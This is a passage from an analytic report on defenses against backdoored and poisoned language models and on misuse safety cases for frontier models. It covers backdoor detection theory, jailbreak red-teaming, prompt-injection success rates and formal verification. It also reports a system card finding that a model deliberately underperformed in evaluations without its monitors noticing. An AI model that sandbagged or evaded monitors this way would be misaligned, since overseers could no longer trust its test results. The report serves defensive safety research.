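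An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognizing triggers affects only the labels of the training examples. A model that acquires the backdoor has learned this rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule just as accurately. The argument holds for any number of parameters.

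Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the sequence, 10,000 triggers were enough for the backdoored models to recognize new ones with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with as much data reached 85–93%. When the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is much harder to learn, both the models and the defenders stayed close to 50%.

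The defender still has to find examples of triggers. For backdoors that respond to a combination of text strings, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labeled them by running the backdoored model. This gave good enough data for combinations of up to eight strings, but with ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

An attacker who can edit the weights directly does not face this limit. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that writes cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that even a defender with full access cannot bring out the hidden behavior.

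### Trigger frequency and VC dimension

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a defender can tell that a model has a backdoor, while Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether the defender can recognize the trigger when the model receives it. They define a game for functions that output yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class, such as all networks of a certain design.
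2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share q of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The result depends on the VC dimension, V, of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible pattern of answers. For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed probability of winning is

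max(1/2, 1 − Θ(Vq)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and V is large. Reliable detection is therefore possible only if q is far below 1/V.

Rarer triggers are easier to detect. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote. Each round can use only about 1/(5q) inputs, because a larger sample would too often include one that the backdoor has changed. Learning accurately takes many more than V inputs, so 1/q has to be much larger than V.

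The VC dimension of a network can be of the same order as its parameter count, N, or larger. With 16-bit weights, it is at most 16N, because the network can represent at most 2^(16N) different functions. For Qwen3-8B, this upper bound is 131 billion.

If the VC dimension V equals N, or 8.19 billion, the threshold 1/V is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proof bounds the defender's error by about 15Vq, where q is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, so it guarantees a 99% chance of winning only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 12 trillion. If the backdoor affects one in a million, Vq is about 8,000, and no defender can do better than a coin flip against the worst attacker. A class with a VC dimension 100 times as large would need triggers 100 times as rare for the same guarantee.

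These figures describe the worst function and the worst distribution in the class, so a real model could be much easier to defend. Kaneko also notes that VC bounds are loose for current language models.

In other ways, the theorem is too optimistic. The defender's strategy takes exponential time, and the theorem assumes that the attacker cannot choose the trigger. If attackers could choose it, as they do when they plant a secret phrase, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell them apart.

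Some classes of functions become impossible to defend against backdoors when the defender is limited to polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can reliably find backdoors across all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, even if the backdoor changes the output for only one input. The proof assumes that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behavior was the original.

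A model's structure can make detection easy, however. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. With 1,000 leaves and uniformly random inputs, the chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the original tree reaches the trigger's leaf after a questions and the backdoored tree after b, the trees disagree on at least a share 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. To keep that share below q = 10⁻¹², a + b must be at least 40. Unless the original leaf was unusually deep, the backdoored one must then be at least 20 questions deep, so the defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf that deep.

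This test requires one run of the tree and no learning. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar tests that exploit how a neural network computes its answer, but have few examples. They are interested in backdoors because a model might behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training. Ordinary training could produce such behavior, so they doubt that a defense based on relearning the model would remove it.

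### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defenses work without detecting hidden triggers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the results. Each of the three inputs looks random, so all three answers are correct more than half of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors very unlikely.

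The same idea can neutralize a backdoor that affects a small share of inputs. The defender gives the model random inputs instead of the suspicious one, choosing them so that their correct answers determine the correct answer for the suspicious input. Randomized smoothing also queries the model many times, but only near the original input, where an attacker could have changed every answer.

This method requires only query access to the model, so its guarantees depend on the task rather than on N. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove them for tasks where the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to ordinary prompts have this kind of structure.

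Retraining on clean data, a more familiar remedy, fails if the backdoor is part of the network's design. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of two backdoored networks and retrained them on clean ImageNet images. Afterwards, a backdoor stored in the weights succeeded less than 2% of the time, while one built into the network's connections still succeeded 96.2% of the time. In a related user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed such a connection.

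## What safety cases for frontier models can take from these guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which they hold. A robustness guarantee would be one piece of evidence. The claim that a model will not give dangerous help to a malicious user is one test of how much such a guarantee could support.

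### From the claim to the evidence

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Three of the six authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Without safeguards, the developer's model could help someone cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. These include refusal training, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, identity checks, account bans and payments for reported jailbreaks.

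The top claim is that the expected harm the model adds stays below a threshold. It rests on three narrower claims:

- The model can push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The safeguards keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

Most of the evidence concerns how well the safeguards work. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team, whose members earn money for getting past the safeguards, tries to get them answered. The developer records how long this takes and converts the time into risk with the formula

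expected harm per year = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer compares this figure with the risk if nobody had released the model. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attempts take longer.

Suppose an attempt needs 60 answers and a novice would ask for three a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If jailbreaking adds two days per answer, the attempt takes 140 days. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only 2% for 140, the safeguards cut the risk by a factor of 25. A universal jailbreak, which works on any request, makes the safeguards much less effective because the attacker has to find it only once. If finding it takes 30 days, the attempt takes 50. If somebody posts the jailbreak online,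 the attempt takes 20 days again.

The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and commits to fixing serious problems within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues call their risk formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they have no solution for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. Six claims in their case, including the claim that the test requests resemble real ones, rest at least partly on expert judgment.

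### Where a certificate could fit

A safety case needs a lower limit on the effort required to break a model's safeguards. Red teaming can show that safeguards are weak, but the attacks it finds only set an upper limit on that effort, since an easier attack may exist. A certificate could in principle provide the lower limit.

An attacker will use whichever method is easiest. A certificate against 20 added tokens rules out one method, but no prompt certificate covers rewording. If rewording the request successfully takes an afternoon, an attacker still needs only an afternoon, even with the certificate in place.

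Guarantees about training support the safety case's claim even less directly. Robust averaging limits the error in a gradient, but no known formula converts that error into the probability that the finished model will help a malicious user. A vote among models trained on separate shards of the data can be used to prove that 250 poisoned documents did not change an answer, but the answer might have been harmful even without them.

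Clymer and colleagues dismiss data poisoning in their example because, they argue, nobody who might poison a model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. That argument doesn't apply to every threat, since a government might plant a backdoor for its own use. A certificate based on the number of poisoned examples would help in that case, if it could cover pretraining without making the model much less capable.

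Some of their other evidence has already weakened. In 2025, they wrote that language models did not appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's new model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that it would do so unprompted, but a safety case can no longer rely on the model lacking the ability.

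### What developers rely on instead

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind support their safety claims mainly with tests, monitoring and expert judgment. The evidence described here includes no formal robustness certificates.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with known jailbreaks, automated attackers that adapt over several turns, and four private red-teaming organizations. One part of the automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under attack. The red-teamers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. The four outside organizations found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

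OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning. It aims to make them hard to find, and does not conclude that the model is secure. As in Clymer and colleagues' example, its claim is about the resources an attacker needs, but no theorem converts 200,000 GPU-hours of searching into a lower bound on those resources.

High success rates for defenses can also look more reassuring than they should. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker at the lower rate would still have even odds of succeeding within about 330 attempts. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure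 applies only to the technique Anthropic already knew about.

Anthropic's misuse safeguards are largely separate from the model they protect. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic says that in the earlier Fable 5, requests that triggered the cybersecurity classifiers went to a weaker model. A certificate for the underlying model alone would therefore be weak evidence about the system that most customers use. Anthropic has also tested its agents' resistance to hidden instructions with adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks.

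Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own using a chain of claims, with likelihoods expressed in words. For example, it calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". The support includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an assessment of the current models. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken any argument from earlier, smaller models.

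Google DeepMind describes two kinds of misuse safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability because it does badly on proxy tasks for that capability. Once a model has the capability, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the model's safeguards prevent misuse. A larger model may be too capable for an inability case, even if it is no easier to attack.

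### What the EU asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to a model or recalling it, began to apply on August 2, 2026.

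Signatories to the code agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The code doesn't require a proof or set a numerical standard. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognize that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and that it is important to continuously assess whether their safeguards work. For jailbreaks, the state of the art is still mostly red-teaming and classifiers. If someone developed a practical certificate against reworded requests, regulators could come to expect it under the state-of-the-art provision.

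### A statistical guarantee that ignores model size

Ordinary testing can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, N. Suppose a model fails on a share p of some distribution of prompts. The probability that m independent random prompts from it produce no failures is (1 − p)^m, or about e^(−pm) when p is small. This equals 5% when pm = ln 20 ≈ 3. So after m tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/m.

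A million tests without a failure limit the failure rate to three in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure. The developer must also recognize failures. If the graders miss half of them at random, the limit from m tests doubles from 3/m to 6/m.

The formula bounds how common bad prompts are, and it works for any model because it uses only test results. However, the test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use, and an attacker can choose prompts that hardly ever appear in that distribution. Suppose a backdoor responds to one particular pair of tokens from Qwen3's vocabulary. A million tests on random pairs would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finding it, but an attacker who knows the pair can trigger it every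 time.

OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers partly addresses this. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This better measures resistance to a persistent attacker, but the result still applies only to the kinds of attackers in the test.

One could apply the formula to attackers instead of prompts. If the four organizations that tested GPT-6 Astra were a random sample of skilled teams, the developer could be 95% confident only that at most 53% of such teams would succeed. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 teams to try and fail. The calculation would also assume that malicious users resemble the hired teams and work independently, but one successful attacker can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use.

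### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more ambitious standard. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, as builders of critical infrastructure must. Their approach has three components:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
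- **Safety specification.** A precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A program that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that controls a water network, the world model might describe how pumps and valves affect pressure, and the specification might require the pressure to stay below the level that bursts a pipe. The verifier could check each proposed pumping schedule before anyone uses it. It would not need to analyze the neural network that produced the schedule, so it would avoid the difficulty of verifying billions of parameters.

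Critics doubt that this approach will work for less orderly problems. Some point to chip design, which is an unusually favorable case because engineers can treat the hardware as ones and zeros and design it to be easy to test. Even so, engineers formally verify only small parts of a chip and use randomized simulation for the rest. The critics also expect AI capabilities to advance faster than verification.

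Supporters reply that a proof has to be done only once. Many teams or computers can work on different proofs in parallel, and each proof can assume what others guarantee, so nobody has to prove everything about a large system at once. AI has strengthened this reply by making proofs much easier to produce. The reply still doesn't answer the more basic objection that a proof is only as good as its world model and specification. Water pressure has an accepted physical description, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people would use a chatbot's answers.

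### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) showed how much easier proofs had become to produce. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

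The team started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a statement about all possible inputs below a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, the proofs for 239 such tests show that on every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

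Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified every step. Users don't have to trust Claude, because Rocq rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. The strength of the guarantee doesn't depend on how many parameters Claude has. A more capable model can only help, by finding proofs a weaker one would miss.

The guarantee assumes a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bugs, such as a wrong answer that causes no crash. The software that the proof assumes is correct can also contain errors. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in the Lean software that runs it.

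### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs that are easier to produce could strengthen the parts of a safety case that concern the software around a model. A developer might prove that an agent's commands cannot reach files outside a permitted folder, or that no answer reaches a user before the output classifier has checked it. Such a proof can allow for any model output, so it would hold for a model of any size, even one with a backdoor. But proving that the classifier always runs does not prove that it recognizes harmful answers.

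*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post from the formal verification company Runtime Verification, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in stating what to prove. It describes an AI system that had to express in formal language the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system wrote that x had to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable.

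They also report that formal descriptions of real software written by frontier models scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. Anthropic's project avoided part of this problem by working directly on compiled programs and taking its specifications from existing tests.

"Does not help a malicious user" has no precise meaning for a language model, unlike "does not crash" for a program. Anthropic explains that high-risk cybersecurity work, such as developing an exploit, can be part of a legitimate security test. Whether it is harmful depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission. Two users could send identical prompts and receive identical answers, and only one of them might cause harm, so a specification that refers only to the text could not distinguish the two cases.

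The boundary between allowed and blocked requests also changes. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic consulted experts, revised the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it to allow many more harmless requests. A proof that the model obeyed the original rules would not have shown that those rules were right.

OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful operation. To cover this, a specification would have to describe what the user already knows, what other tools they have and what they intend to do next.
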